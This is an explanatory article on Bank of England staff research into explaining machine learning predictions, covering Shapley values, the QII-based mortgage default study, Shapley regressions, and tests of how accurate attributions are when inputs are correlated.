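# Bank of England research on explaining machine learning models: the mortgage default study and Shapley regressions

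## What has to be explained, and how a Shapley value is computed

Since 2019, staff at the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, have published research on explaining the predictions of machine learning models. A machine learning model is a prediction rule that an algorithm fits to data, without a person specifying the form of the relationship in advance. These models can predict better than older statistical models, but people who inspect them can rarely tell why they made a particular prediction.

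This research centres on two papers. Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, measured how much each input to a model of mortgage defaults contributed to its predictions. The loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and the interest rate were among the main drivers, though the explanations differed considerably between groups of loans. Joseph (2019), in *From interpretability to inference*, asked whether what a model has learned from an input is signal or noise. Joseph's test, the Shapley regression, is a linear regression of the actual outcome on the inputs' contributions to the model's predictions.

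The Bank of England issues banknotes, sets the official interest rate to keep inflation at 2%, and works to keep the financial system stable. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank, supervises around 1,292 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms, and requires them to hold enough capital and control their risks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is an independent public body that regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms. According to the Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?*, the FCA is responsible for ensuring that customers, including those who take out mortgages, are treated fairly. A bank that uses a model to make lending decisions can therefore answer to the PRA for its soundness and to the FCA for how it treats applicants.

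Neither work is a statement of policy by any of these bodies. Both came out as staff working papers, a series the Bank describes as research in progress. The notice on such papers, for example on Varadi's *Identifying the transmission channels of credit supply shocks to household debt*, attributes the views solely to the authors and says they should not be taken as Bank policy. The papers can also change after they are issued. Joseph's, for example, has had three titles since March 2019 and was last revised in December 2024. Bank Underground, the staff blog, has a similar status. When it opened, its managing editor, Lewis (2015), wrote in *The Bank of England enters the blogosphere…* that authors write in an individual capacity and that there is no "house view", though staff analysis does feed into policymaking.

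### Why a flexible model is hard to read

In a Bank Underground post of May 2019, Joseph starts from a bank that has to decide whether to give a customer a mortgage. The usual tool is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability of default. With two inputs it looks like this, where p is the probability of default:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ × loan-to-value + b₂ × interest rate

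Anyone can read the weights. If b₁ were 0.04 (an invented figure), each extra percentage point of loan-to-value would multiply the odds of default by about 1.04, for every applicant and at every interest rate. A credit officer can check the weight's sign, compare its size with experience, and object if either looks wrong. The drawback is that the shape of the relationship is chosen before the formula is fitted to the data. If risk climbs steeply only when loan-to-value and the interest rate are both high, this regression will miss it unless somebody adds a term for it.

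A neural network or a large collection of decision trees can learn that kind of bend unaided, given enough data, but it has no single number for the weight of the interest rate. Joseph attributes this to the fact that many different parameter settings can describe the same model. For example, swapping two of a neural network's internal units, along with all their connections, moves the parameters but leaves every prediction unchanged. A supervisor who could see every parameter would therefore still not know what drives the model's output, which is known as the black box problem. Explainability is the degree to which someone can nonetheless tell a person why the model gives its outputs.

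One way round the problem is to examine how the model's output responds to its inputs instead of interpreting its parameters. Some methods give each input one score for the whole dataset. Others divide a single prediction among the inputs, and each input's share is called its attribution. The second kind provides more information, since an analyst can also average the attributions over many loans.

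### The Shapley value

Both Bank papers split a prediction among a model's inputs using a rule that the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953. He designed it to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among people whose skills overlap or complement each other. For a model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is what they jointly produce.

Put the inputs in some order. Start from the prediction with none of them known, reveal them one at a time, and note how far the prediction moves as each one arrives. Do this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average of its movements. As a formula, for input i in a model with n inputs:

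φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when i becomes known too.

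In an invented example, a model with two inputs predicts a default risk for an applicant of 2% when given neither input, 5% with loan-to-value alone, 3% with the interest rate alone, and 8% with both. The inputs can be added in two orders, with either loan-to-value or the interest rate first.

| Order | Loan-to-value adds | Interest rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
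| Interest rate first | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 2 |

Loan-to-value gets ½[(5−2)+(8−3)] = 4 percentage points and the interest rate gets ½[(3−2)+(8−5)] = 2. These add up to the 6-point difference between the starting value of 2% and the prediction of 8%. Alone, loan-to-value adds 3 points and the interest rate adds 1. The other 2 points appear only when both inputs are present, and the Shapley value gives one to each input. A reader who sees only the 4 and the 2 cannot tell that the inputs interacted.

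The appeal of the rule lies in its properties, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out for the case of model predictions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value (efficiency).
- An input that the model never uses gets zero (the dummy property).
- Two inputs that play the same part in the model, and have the same values in the case and in the reference it is compared with, get equal shares (symmetry).

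The rule is also linear, so if a lender averages two models, the attributions for the averaged model are the averages of the two sets of attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, shows that among methods that write a prediction as a starting value plus one term per input, only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The starting value and the terms add up exactly to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

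The uniqueness result is weaker than it sounds, because the formula takes v(S) as given and a fitted model does not supply it. Sundararajan and Najmi found that researchers had defined v(S) in several ways that give very different attributions. They argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

### Absent inputs and background data

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so analysts usually treat an input as "absent" by averaging the model's predictions over that input's values in background data, a set of reference cases. To get the 5% in the example, an analyst keeps the applicant's own loan-to-value, takes the interest rate from the first background loan, and runs the model. The analyst repeats this with the rate from every other background loan and averages the predictions. When no input is known, all the values come from the background loans, so the 2% is the model's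 average prediction over those loans.

An attribution is therefore always relative to the loans in the background. Suppose the analyst switches to a background of loans that all have the applicant's loan-to-value, with the same mix of interest rates as before. The starting value is now 5%. Revealing loan-to-value changes nothing, because every reference loan already has it, and revealing the interest rate raises the prediction to 8%. Loan-to-value gets ½[(5−5)+(8−8)] = 0 and the interest rate gets ½[(8−5)+(8−5)] = 3. Loan-to-value has gone from two thirds of the explanation to none of it, although the model and the applicant are the same.

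The choice of background can even change an attribution's sign. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a model that adds up its four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, each input's attribution equals its value. Against 100 random points between 0 and 10, the starting value is 20.36 and the attributions become −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. In both cases, the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output of 10. The second set is negative because, for a model that only adds, an attribution is the input minus its background average, and all four inputs are below their averages in the second background.

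No background is right for all purposes. The most usable advice seems to be that of *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), which recommends choosing the background to suit the question being asked. A declined applicant who asks how their application differed from successful ones needs accepted loans as the background. A risk manager who asks why a loan looks worse than the rest of the loan book needs the whole book. Some backgrounds explain almost nothing. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that a background clustered tightly around the case itself produces attributions of zero unless the model's function is strongly curved there. In Joseph's own application, a trial of how well the public understands a Bank policy announcement, the background is the group that read the ordinary text. The zero point for age is therefore about 41, the group's average, and Joseph notes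 that it would change with a different background.

Averaging out also mixes the applicant's values with other people's, which causes problems when inputs are correlated. A reader of the Bank Underground post argued that when inputs multiply each other, "leaving one out" has no clear meaning, and replacing each input by its average can reduce both contributions to zero. The reader is right about the first point, but the full Shapley calculation avoids the second because it still credits each input with half of the joint effect. Joseph replied that the method averages over a representative piece of the data and assumes that the inputs are roughly independent.

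An analyst can avoid the mixing by averaging only over background cases that share the applicant's known values. But the attributions then lose one of the properties above, that an input the model doesn't use gets zero. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients, and the model used only three of its ten inputs. Under this kind of averaging, the unused inputs still got non-zero attributions. Such attributions could make a lender seem to be using a forbidden input that it had properly kept out of its model.

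### Why the numbers are usually approximate

Two inputs give four combinations to evaluate, ten give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. Each combination needs a model run for every background case, so analysts estimate Shapley values by sampling. Some methods draw random orders of the inputs, including Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which the mortgage study uses. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates a selection of combinations and estimates the attributions with a weighted linear regression. Analysts can also reduce the number of model runs by using a small sample of the background data, commonly 100 cases.

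The shortcuts can change the explanation a customer receives. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran the same procedure on the same trained model and the same applicants, drawing a new background of 100 cases each time. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. In a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the leading input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. That figure comes from one type of neural network, and on the German data the leading input kept first place in about 96–97% of runs. The larger dataset has only ten inputs, so the procedure can cover all 1,024 combinations, and the differences there probably come from the draw of the background.

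In the same experiments, compressing the background into a few typical cases made the results much more repeatable. It also moved them away from the results obtained with the full background, because a compressed background is a different reference group. Anyone checking a reported attribution therefore needs the model, the background data and the sampling settings, and should run the calculation more than once.

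### An attribution is not a cause

Even an exact Shapley value describes the model, not the borrower. In the invented example, the interest rate accounts for 2 points of predicted risk, but cutting the rate would not necessarily cut the risk of default by 2 points. Lenders tend to charge more to people they already consider risky, so the rate may stand in for past arrears or an unsteady income missing from the model's data, which a lower rate would not change. Policymakers often want to know what effect such a change would have. Joseph's post gives the difficulty of knowing how relationships shift under policy action as one reason for wanting interpretable models, but the attributions alone do not resolve it.

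Shapley values also do not show whether the model is right. If a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data, its attributions still add up just as well as those of a good model. Joseph's paper calls the decomposition purely descriptive for this reason. The regression on Shapley values is an attempt to connect it to the data generating process, which is the true relationship plus noise that produced the data.

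## Explaining a mortgage default model, and checking the explanation

Mortgage default is a good test case for an explanation method because economists already know a lot about what causes it. Bracke and colleagues used data on 6 million UK mortgages to fit two models that predict how likely a borrower is to default: a simple linear model and a gradient boosted tree model. A decision tree arrives at a number through a series of yes-or-no questions about a loan, such as whether its loan-to-value ratio is above 85%. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can include a question about the interest rate only for loans with a high loan-to-value ratio, so the model can pick up combinations of risks that nobody specified in advance.

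The authors treated the boosted model as a black box, changing its inputs and recording its outputs without examining the trees. They used Quantitative Input Influence (QII), a method that two of them, Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen, had developed with Yair Zick at Carnegie Mellon University.

### How QII works

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) illustrates the idea with a moving company that uses a model to screen job applicants. The model's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The model approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number approved does not change. When the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. The model therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, which the correlation between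 gender and hiring could not have shown.

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a model gives a yes only for people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person on a low income, changing either input alone still gives a no, although both matter. In a US census dataset, the three authors found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no input had any influence on the model's answer by itself. QII therefore also randomises sets of inputs.

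For a single mortgage, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the loan as it is.
2. Choose a set of inputs. Replace the loan's values for those inputs with the values from a randomly drawn loan, leave the rest alone, and run the model again. Repeat this with many drawn loans and average the predictions.
3. Randomise one more input along with the set, and average again. Subtract this average from the one in step 2. The difference is the extra input's marginal influence, given that set.
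4. Average the input's marginal influence over all the orders in which the inputs could be randomised. The result is its Shapley value.

QII starts with every input known and removes information, whereas the calculation in the previous section started with nothing and added it, but the answer is the same. In the invented example, the prediction for the applicant is 8%. Randomising loan-to-value lowers it to 3%, and then randomising the interest rate lowers it to 2%, so loan-to-value accounts for 5 points and the rate for 1. If the rate is randomised first, the prediction falls to 5% and then to 2%, so each input accounts for 3 points. The averages are again 4 points for loan-to-value and 2 for the rate. If the replacement values come from the whole loan book, QII gives the same attributions as a SHAP calculation that averages over the whole loan book as background data, apart from sampling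 error.

*Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) identifies two drawbacks of QII: it takes a lot of computing, and it requires the model's output for cases that are not in the data. The computing is often manageable. Datta and colleagues drew 37,000 samples, enough to give more than a 95% chance that the error was at most 0.01. On an ordinary computer, calculating one person's Shapley values took about 9 seconds for a model made of decision trees, but 42 minutes for a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that is much slower to run. The need for outputs on cases outside the data is harder to deal with, and it matters most when inputs are correlated.

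### Five questions about the same model

Jung and Bracke, who described the mortgage study on Bank Underground, argue that no single explanation suits everyone, because people who ask "why?" want to know different things. They distinguish five types of explanation:

| Type | Question | Who might ask | What the study offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why this result in this case? | A customer | Attributions for one loan |
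| 2 | What drives the predictions in general? | A manager at the lender | Attributions averaged over thousands of loans |
| 3 | How does the model differ from a simpler one? | A manager considering new credit risk software | The averages for both models, side by side |
| 4 | How does the model work? | A manager or a regulator | A plot of attributions against the input's value |
| 5 | What will it do under new conditions? | Anyone who will rely on it later | Simulations on data not used to train or test it |

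A customer might want to know why the interest rate they are offered is high and what would lower it. For one borrower, the reason might be the high price of the house. The study's model predicts default and does not set interest rates, so its attributions could be used to answer only the part of the question about default risk.

An example from the original QII paper shows what an explanation of a single case can add. A model trained on the census data classed a 23-year-old man born in Vietnam as having a low income, although he reported capital gains of more than $14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were in the low-income group, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin had counted against him. According to the QII results, the main reasons for the classification were his marital status, family relationship and education.

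### What drove the predictions

The age of the mortgage was the most important driver in both models, ahead of loan-to-value and the current interest rate, whose influence is in line with earlier research in economics and finance. The study measures attributions in log-odds, the left-hand side of the logistic regression formula. An attribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of default compared with the background, and −0.7 roughly halves them.

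Later evidence makes the importance of mortgage age plausible. *Mortgage arrears risk among UK first-time buyers*, an FCA research note (Scott, 2026), found that the probability of falling into arrears rises over the first few years of a loan and then levels off. It also found that a loan-to-value above 80%, and particularly above 90%, was among the strongest signs of risk. These findings support the mortgage study's list of drivers but not its exact order, since Scott studied only first-time buyers and counted a shortfall of two or more payments as arrears.

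The simple and boosted models had very similar drivers overall, with the interest rate one of the few exceptions. This offers some reassurance to a manager who already trusts the simple model, and shows where to look for differences. But both models were trained on the same loans, so any misleading pattern in those loans could affect both. Two models can also have similar drivers on average but very different drivers for the same borrower's result.

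To show how the models work, Jung and Bracke plotted each borrower's interest rate against its contribution to the predicted risk. The linear model's points form a straight line, while Jung and Bracke describe the boosted model's as a "slightly muddled up-and-down of dots". If the boosted model added up a separate curve for each input, every borrower with the same interest rate would get the same attribution, and the points would form a single curve. Different attributions for borrowers with the same rate therefore suggest that the effect of the rate depends on something else about the loan, although sampling error can also scatter the points.

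Averages hide this kind of variation. If a high rate added 1 to the log-odds for half the loans and subtracted 1 for the other half, its average attribution would be zero. Averaging the sizes without the signs, as many analysts do, would give 1 but lose the direction. Bracke and colleagues therefore used clustering, which automatically groups similar cases, to find groups of explanations for different parts of the data. A risk manager can then see what drives the predictions for each group. This is probably the most useful part of the study for a lender, because a single list of drivers could describe a typical loan that hardly any borrower has.

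### A mortgage at 10%

Jung and Bracke consider predictions under new conditions the hardest to explain. They ask what each model would predict at an interest rate of 10%, which is outside the range of their plot. A reader can extend the linear model's line to find out, but the boosted model has no such line.

The boosted model would still produce a prediction for a loan at 10%. Its trees split loans at interest rate thresholds that all lie within the range of the training data, so raising the rate past the highest threshold changes nothing. The model would therefore treat a loan at 10% like an otherwise identical loan at the highest rate in the training data, however much harder the payments were to meet. The linear model would at least predict a change, but the data don't support its prediction either, because nothing in them shows that the line stays straight up to 10%.

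The study includes simulations on data that the boosted model has not seen, because testing the model is the only way to find out how it behaves on such data. The simulations can show what the model would predict, but not whether the prediction would be right, since nobody has yet observed how such loans turn out.

Bracke and colleagues conclude that "notable model uncertainties do remain" and that people who rely on machine learning models should know about them. Jung and Bracke add that explanations of these models will always be approximate, and they expect lenders to need other checks that a model works well.

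### Testing explanations against a known answer

Nobody knows the true causes of default in 6 million real mortgages, so the study could compare its explanations only with earlier research. Researchers can set the true answer themselves when they use artificial data. Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank's Model Review and Development Division, reported such a test in *Explainability in machine learning*, published on Bank Underground in June 2026.

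They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. On each, the authors fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They then applied SHAP and three other explanation methods:

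- LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions around one case.
- Partial dependence plots, which trace the average prediction as one input varies.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

Each method produced a ranking of the inputs, which the authors compared with the ranking by the true weights. They repeated the whole exercise 500 times and reported results for the top 10 inputs. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. With ten inputs, moving the most important one to last place and the others up by one gives a correlation of about 0.45.

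When the inputs were independent, all four methods scored close to 1. When the inputs were correlated, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and the model, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no importance moved up. A lender has only one dataset and cannot tell whether its explanation is inaccurate in this way.

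The median correlation between inputs, ignoring signs, was about 0.20, which the authors consider typical of credit risk data. Some pairs were more strongly correlated and may account for much of the damage, so the test does not establish that correlations of 0.20 would be harmful by themselves.

This helps to explain an earlier, more favourable result from Spain's central bank. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, Alonso and Carbó (2022) created artificial credit datasets with 50,000 to 150,000 observations and controlled how strongly each input was related to default. SHAP recovered the true importance of the inputs better than permutation importance did, particularly for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosted trees. The accuracy of both methods still varied considerably with the dataset and the model. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that the correlations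 in their data were low, so their test largely avoided the strong correlations under which SHAP did badly in 2026.

### Why correlated inputs cause trouble

Cickovic and Serafino give loan amount and monthly repayment as an example of inputs that naturally go together. Take a borrower with a £300,000 loan who repays £1,600 a month (invented figures). To measure the influence of the repayment, the explanation method replaces it with other borrowers' repayments, one of which might be £450. At £450 a month, the loan would take more than 55 years to repay even without interest. The training data probably contains no such loan, so the model's prediction for it may be close to arbitrary, but that prediction still goes into the average. As with the 10% loan, the explanation of an ordinary mortgage can therefore depend on the model's predictions for unrealistic ones.

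Correlation also affects what the model learns. Since the repayment tends to rise with the loan amount, a model can predict almost equally well from either. Suppose only the loan amount affects risk, but the fitted model relies on the repayment. An explanation that attributes the prediction entirely to the repayment would then describe the model correctly. Cickovic and Serafino's test would count it as an error, because they scored explanations against the weights that generated the data, not against what each model had learned.

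Their results therefore combine two possible failures. The model may have learned the wrong relationship, or the explanation may misdescribe the model. The linear regression could help to separate them. Each input's SHAP attribution in that model is its fitted weight times its distance from its background average. Impossible loans cannot distort these attributions, because the model applies the same weights to every loan. If its SHAP ranking is wrong, the cause must be the fitted weights or the scoring method, for example if some inputs vary more than others.

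Separate evidence indicates that the explanations are part of the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. All six methods were explaining the same model, so what the model had learned cannot account for the disagreement.

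Which failure matters depends on the question. A declined applicant needs to know what the lender's model did, even if the model was wrong. Someone who wants to know what makes borrowers default also needs the model to be right.

### Does the criticism apply to QII?

Cickovic and Serafino did not test QII, but like the usual form of SHAP, it replaces inputs with random draws regardless of the values of the other inputs, so it creates the same impossible loans. The main inputs in the mortgage study are unlikely to be independent, because lenders usually charge more when loan-to-value is high and borrowers reduce what they owe as a mortgage ages. The order of the three drivers and the sizes of their shares are therefore less certain than the finding that all three matter.

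Datta and colleagues deliberately break the correlations between inputs because they want to know which inputs a model actually uses. They tested their measure, QII, by training models with and without gender as an input. For a logistic regression on the census data, removing gender hardly changed the correlation between gender and the model's output, which went from 0.218 to 0.215, but the influence of gender according to QII fell from 0.036 to exactly zero. An investigator checking whether a lender's model uses gender directly needs a measure that is zero when the model does not. A zero does not rule out discrimination, as Datta and colleagues point out, because the model may be using other inputs that stand in for gender.

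Conditional SHAP fills in absent inputs only with values that fit the known ones. This avoids creating impossible loans, but it sometimes gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey note that conditional SHAP and random replacement give the same results only when the inputs are independent. With real mortgage data, an analyst has to choose between the two methods and should report the choice.

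Cickovic and Serafino consider such alternatives to ordinary SHAP impractical for routine use. Conditional SHAP requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is difficult when there are dozens of them. Causal SHAP requires a diagram of which inputs affect which others, and most projects don't have one. Both methods need a lot of computing and become fragile as the number of inputs grows.

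They suggest grouping correlated inputs under headings such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one attribution for each group. Alonso and Carbó also recommend grouping. QII suits this because it can randomise a group of inputs together, taking their values from the same randomly drawn loan. The loan amount and the repayment would then still match each other, though they might not match the borrower's income. The explanation could no longer separate the loan amount from the repayment, but the data may not support that distinction anyway. Cickovic and Serafino warn that when many inputs are correlated, defining sensible groups can become a research task in itself.

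They also suggest relying less on attributions and examining how the model's output changes under structured "what if" variations. An analyst could raise the interest rate by two percentage points, recalculate the monthly repayment to match, and see how the predicted risk changes. Every loan in such a test would at least be possible. The simulations in the mortgage study already resemble this approach.

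### When an interpretable model is enough

A lender or regulator can also avoid part of the problem by keeping a simpler model for explanation. Scott did this in the arrears study, using data on UK first-time buyers from January 2015 to June 2025. Scott fitted a survival model, a type of regression that estimates the chance of a borrower entering arrears in each six-month period if they have not done so before. Scott also fitted gradient boosted trees, which were better at ranking households by risk, but kept the survival model as the main tool because its coefficients are easier to interpret.

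Scott used the boosted model to make small changes to the choice of inputs and as a benchmark for the survival model's predictions. Using the two models this way makes sense when the aim is to understand arrears. A lender that used the boosted model to approve or decline applicants would still have to explain that model, because another model's coefficients would not account for the lender's decisions. Simpler models do not remove the effects of correlation either. Scott presents the results as associations, not precise or causal estimates, partly because the data do not record job losses or illness after the loan begins.

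Scott suggests that the FCA could use the boosted model internally to illustrate how a different mix of new lending might affect arrears, and to stress-test future policy options. Lending conditions in these uses may differ from those in the training data, as in the 10% example, and Scott cautions that extrapolating to them requires strong assumptions.

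## Testing what a model has learned with a Shapley regression

Attributions alone cannot show whether a model has fitted chance patterns, so Joseph's test compares them with actual outcomes in data kept out of the model's training. If the model has learned something real from an input, outcomes in that data should tend to be higher where the input's attributions are higher, whereas there should be no such link if it has only fitted noise.

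The paper was first titled *Shapley regressions* (Joseph, 2019), then *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*. The current version, from December 2024, is titled *From interpretability to inference*. The three versions differ in their examples and some of their assumptions, so anyone checking a figure needs to know which version it comes from.

### The procedure

1. Divide the data at random into K parts of equal size.
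2. Train the model on all the parts except one, and compute Shapley values for the cases in the part left out.
3. Repeat step 2, leaving out a different part each time, until every case has attributions from a model trained without it.
4. Run a linear regression of the actual outcomes on the attributions.
5. To measure the uncertainty, redraw the training cases at random with replacement, retrain the model and compute the Shapley values again. Do this many times (a bootstrap) and take confidence intervals from the spread of the results.

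The regression in step 4 is:

yᵢ = β₀φ₀ + β₁φ₁ᵢ + … + βₙφₙᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the outcome for case i, φ₁ᵢ is the first input's attribution in that case, φ₀ is the starting value and εᵢ is the error. The model's prediction is the same sum with every coefficient set to 1. The regression finds the coefficients that best fit the outcomes.

Some cases must be left out of the training because a flexible model can partly memorise its training cases, including their noise. Its attributions for those cases would then match the outcomes even if it had learned little. The random division also adds uncertainty, so Joseph suggests repeating the procedure with other divisions and widening the bootstrap interval by the resulting variation.

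The number of parts, K, depends on how quickly the model learns. If its error shrinks in proportion to m^(−ξ), where m is the number of observations, K should be at least m^(1−2ξ), rounded up, plus 1. A model with ξ = ½ learns as fast as an ordinary regression and needs only two parts, but many machine learning models learn more slowly. In the second version, Joseph analysed the financial proficiency scores of 13,874 students and estimated ξ at 0.187 for a random forest. The formula then gives 393 parts, so a single pass requires training 393 forests, and 100 bootstrap rounds would require 39,300.

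### Reading the coefficient

Joseph proves that, with unlimited data, every coefficient is either 1 or 0. When a model learns the true relationship, its attributions equal the true contributions, and the outcome is the sum of those contributions plus noise. Each input that contributes to the outcome therefore gets a coefficient of 1, and any input that plays no part in the data generating process gets 0.

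In a finite sample, the coefficient can take other values. A value below 1 means the model overstates the input's effect, and a value above 1 means it understates it. In the invented mortgage example, loan-to-value had an attribution of 4 percentage points. If its coefficient were 0.5, counting those 4 points as 2 would best fit the outcomes. Random errors in the attributions can also pull a coefficient below 1, even when the attributions are right on average.

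The null hypothesis is that the coefficient is zero or less. The test is one-sided because the sign of an attribution already shows the direction of the effect. For example, if a high income lowers the predicted risk, its attribution is negative. A negative coefficient would mean that outcomes move in the opposite direction to the one the model has learned.

Rejecting the null shows that there is a signal, but not that the model estimates its size correctly. For that, the coefficient should also be close to 1, and the first version suggests 0.9 to 1.1 as an acceptable range. A coefficient near 1 isn't enough by itself either, as an ordinary linear regression shows. In that case, the method reproduces the original regression. Suppose an input has a fitted weight of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01. Its attribution is 0.04 times its distance from the background average, so regressing the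 same outcomes on the attributions gives a coefficient of exactly 1, with a standard error of 0.25. The ratio of estimate to standard error is 4 in both regressions. A pure noise input would also get a coefficient of 1, but its standard error would be so large that the test would rarely reject zero.

An input can have a coefficient of 1 whether it hardly affects the predictions or is the most important input in the model, so the coefficient does not measure importance. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), which applies the method to inflation, describes the coefficient as the strength of the relationship between the Shapley value and the outcome, which is easy to mistake for importance. To show importance, Joseph's earlier versions report a separate share for each input. The share is the input's average portion of the absolute attributions, with a sign taken from a linear model.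 In the Bank Underground post, growth in private debt has a share of +0.084 in a neural network for UK unemployment, or about 8.4% of the model's output. Despite the plus sign, the relationship is positive only when debt growth is below average and turns negative above that.

The coefficient is also an average, so it could be 1 overall even if the model overstates an effect for young people and understates it for old people. According to Joseph's theorem on bias, the estimates are right everywhere only if the coefficient is 1 in every region of the data, so an analyst should rerun the regression on subgroups.

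### Inputs that act together

Under the 2019 post, a reader called Guido raised the objection about inputs that multiply each other, using the model y = x₁ × x₂ as his example. He argued that the contributions depend heavily on the number that replaces a missing input, and that a prediction can be divided unambiguously among inputs only in models that add up separate effects.

Suppose x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so that y = 6, and the two inputs are independent in the background data. If both have a background mean of 0, the prediction is 6 when both inputs are known and 0 otherwise, so each input's Shapley value is ½[(0−0)+(6−0)] = 3. If both means are 1, the prediction is 1 with neither input known, 2 with only x₁ known, 3 with only x₂ known, and 6 with both known. The Shapley value is then ½[(2−1)+(6−3)] = 2 for x₁ and ½[(3−1)+(6−2)] = 3 for x₂.

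The regression has a further problem when both inputs have a mean of 0. Each input gets half of x₁ × x₂ for every observation, so their attributions are identical. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 therefore fit equally well, and the regression cannot test the inputs separately.

Joseph replied by pointing to the assumption that inputs are roughly independent. He also said that Shapley values can recover the exact form of an interaction, as a numerical exercise in the paper showed. He conceded that the analyst has to know this form, but said that the Shapley regression framework makes that possible. He added that he knew of no other decomposition with as many desirable properties.

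The later versions contain a better answer. They use a decomposition from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, which gives interactions their own attributions. With two inputs, each one's main effect is the change in the prediction when it alone becomes known. The interaction is whatever remains:

interaction = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

| Background means | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
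|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With means of 0, all 6 points go to the interaction, as someone who knew the formula would expect. The regression now has one component to test instead of two identical ones. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, also scores interactions, but its scores do not add up to the prediction. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the index can exaggerate interactions or give them what seems to be the wrong sign.

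Guido's objection still holds in part, because the second row of the table differs from the first. The Shapley-Taylor decomposition shows the interaction, but how much of the prediction counts as interaction depends on the background.

The decomposition also produces many more components. Ten inputs have 45 pairs and 120 triples, which makes 175 components up to third order, including the inputs themselves. Stopping at pairs saves work, but the pair terms then absorb all interactions among three or more inputs. The second version suggests merging the less interesting inputs into one group.

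Many of these components will be close to zero, and the regression can give unreliable estimates for them. In the student data, the support vector machine had learned almost nothing about one three-way interaction, whose share of the output rounded to zero, but the interaction's coefficient was about 1.1 million, with a p-value of 0.002. Joseph attributes such results to numerical instability. A small p-value therefore means little unless the component's share is reported with it.

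### A simulation with a known answer

To check the theory, Joseph generated data from a formula:

y = t + t·z₁ + z₁·z₂ + noise

The treatment t is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The treatment raises y by 1 on average, but by more when z₁ is high. Joseph trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on values of t, z₁, z₂ and y. He then split their predictions into seven components: one for each input, one for each pair of inputs and one for all three together.

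As the sample grew, only the coefficients of t, t·z₁ and z₁·z₂, the components in the formula, converged to 1. The 99% intervals for the other coefficients always included zero. Depending on the model, a few hundred to a thousand observations were enough to tell the true components from the spurious ones.

The coefficients of the spurious components did not settle at 0, although the theorem suggests they should. This is probably because the components' attributions shrink as the model improves, which leaves the regression less variation from which to estimate the coefficients. The components' shares of the output did fall towards 0, and this may be a more reliable sign of noise than the coefficients.

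A coefficient could be significant even when the model had not learned the effect's shape accurately. With 1,000 observations, all three models had clearly detected t·z₁, but the random forest still approximated its shape poorly because trees represent a slope as a series of steps. With only 100 observations, the best-fit line through the support vector machine's attributions almost matched the true relationship.

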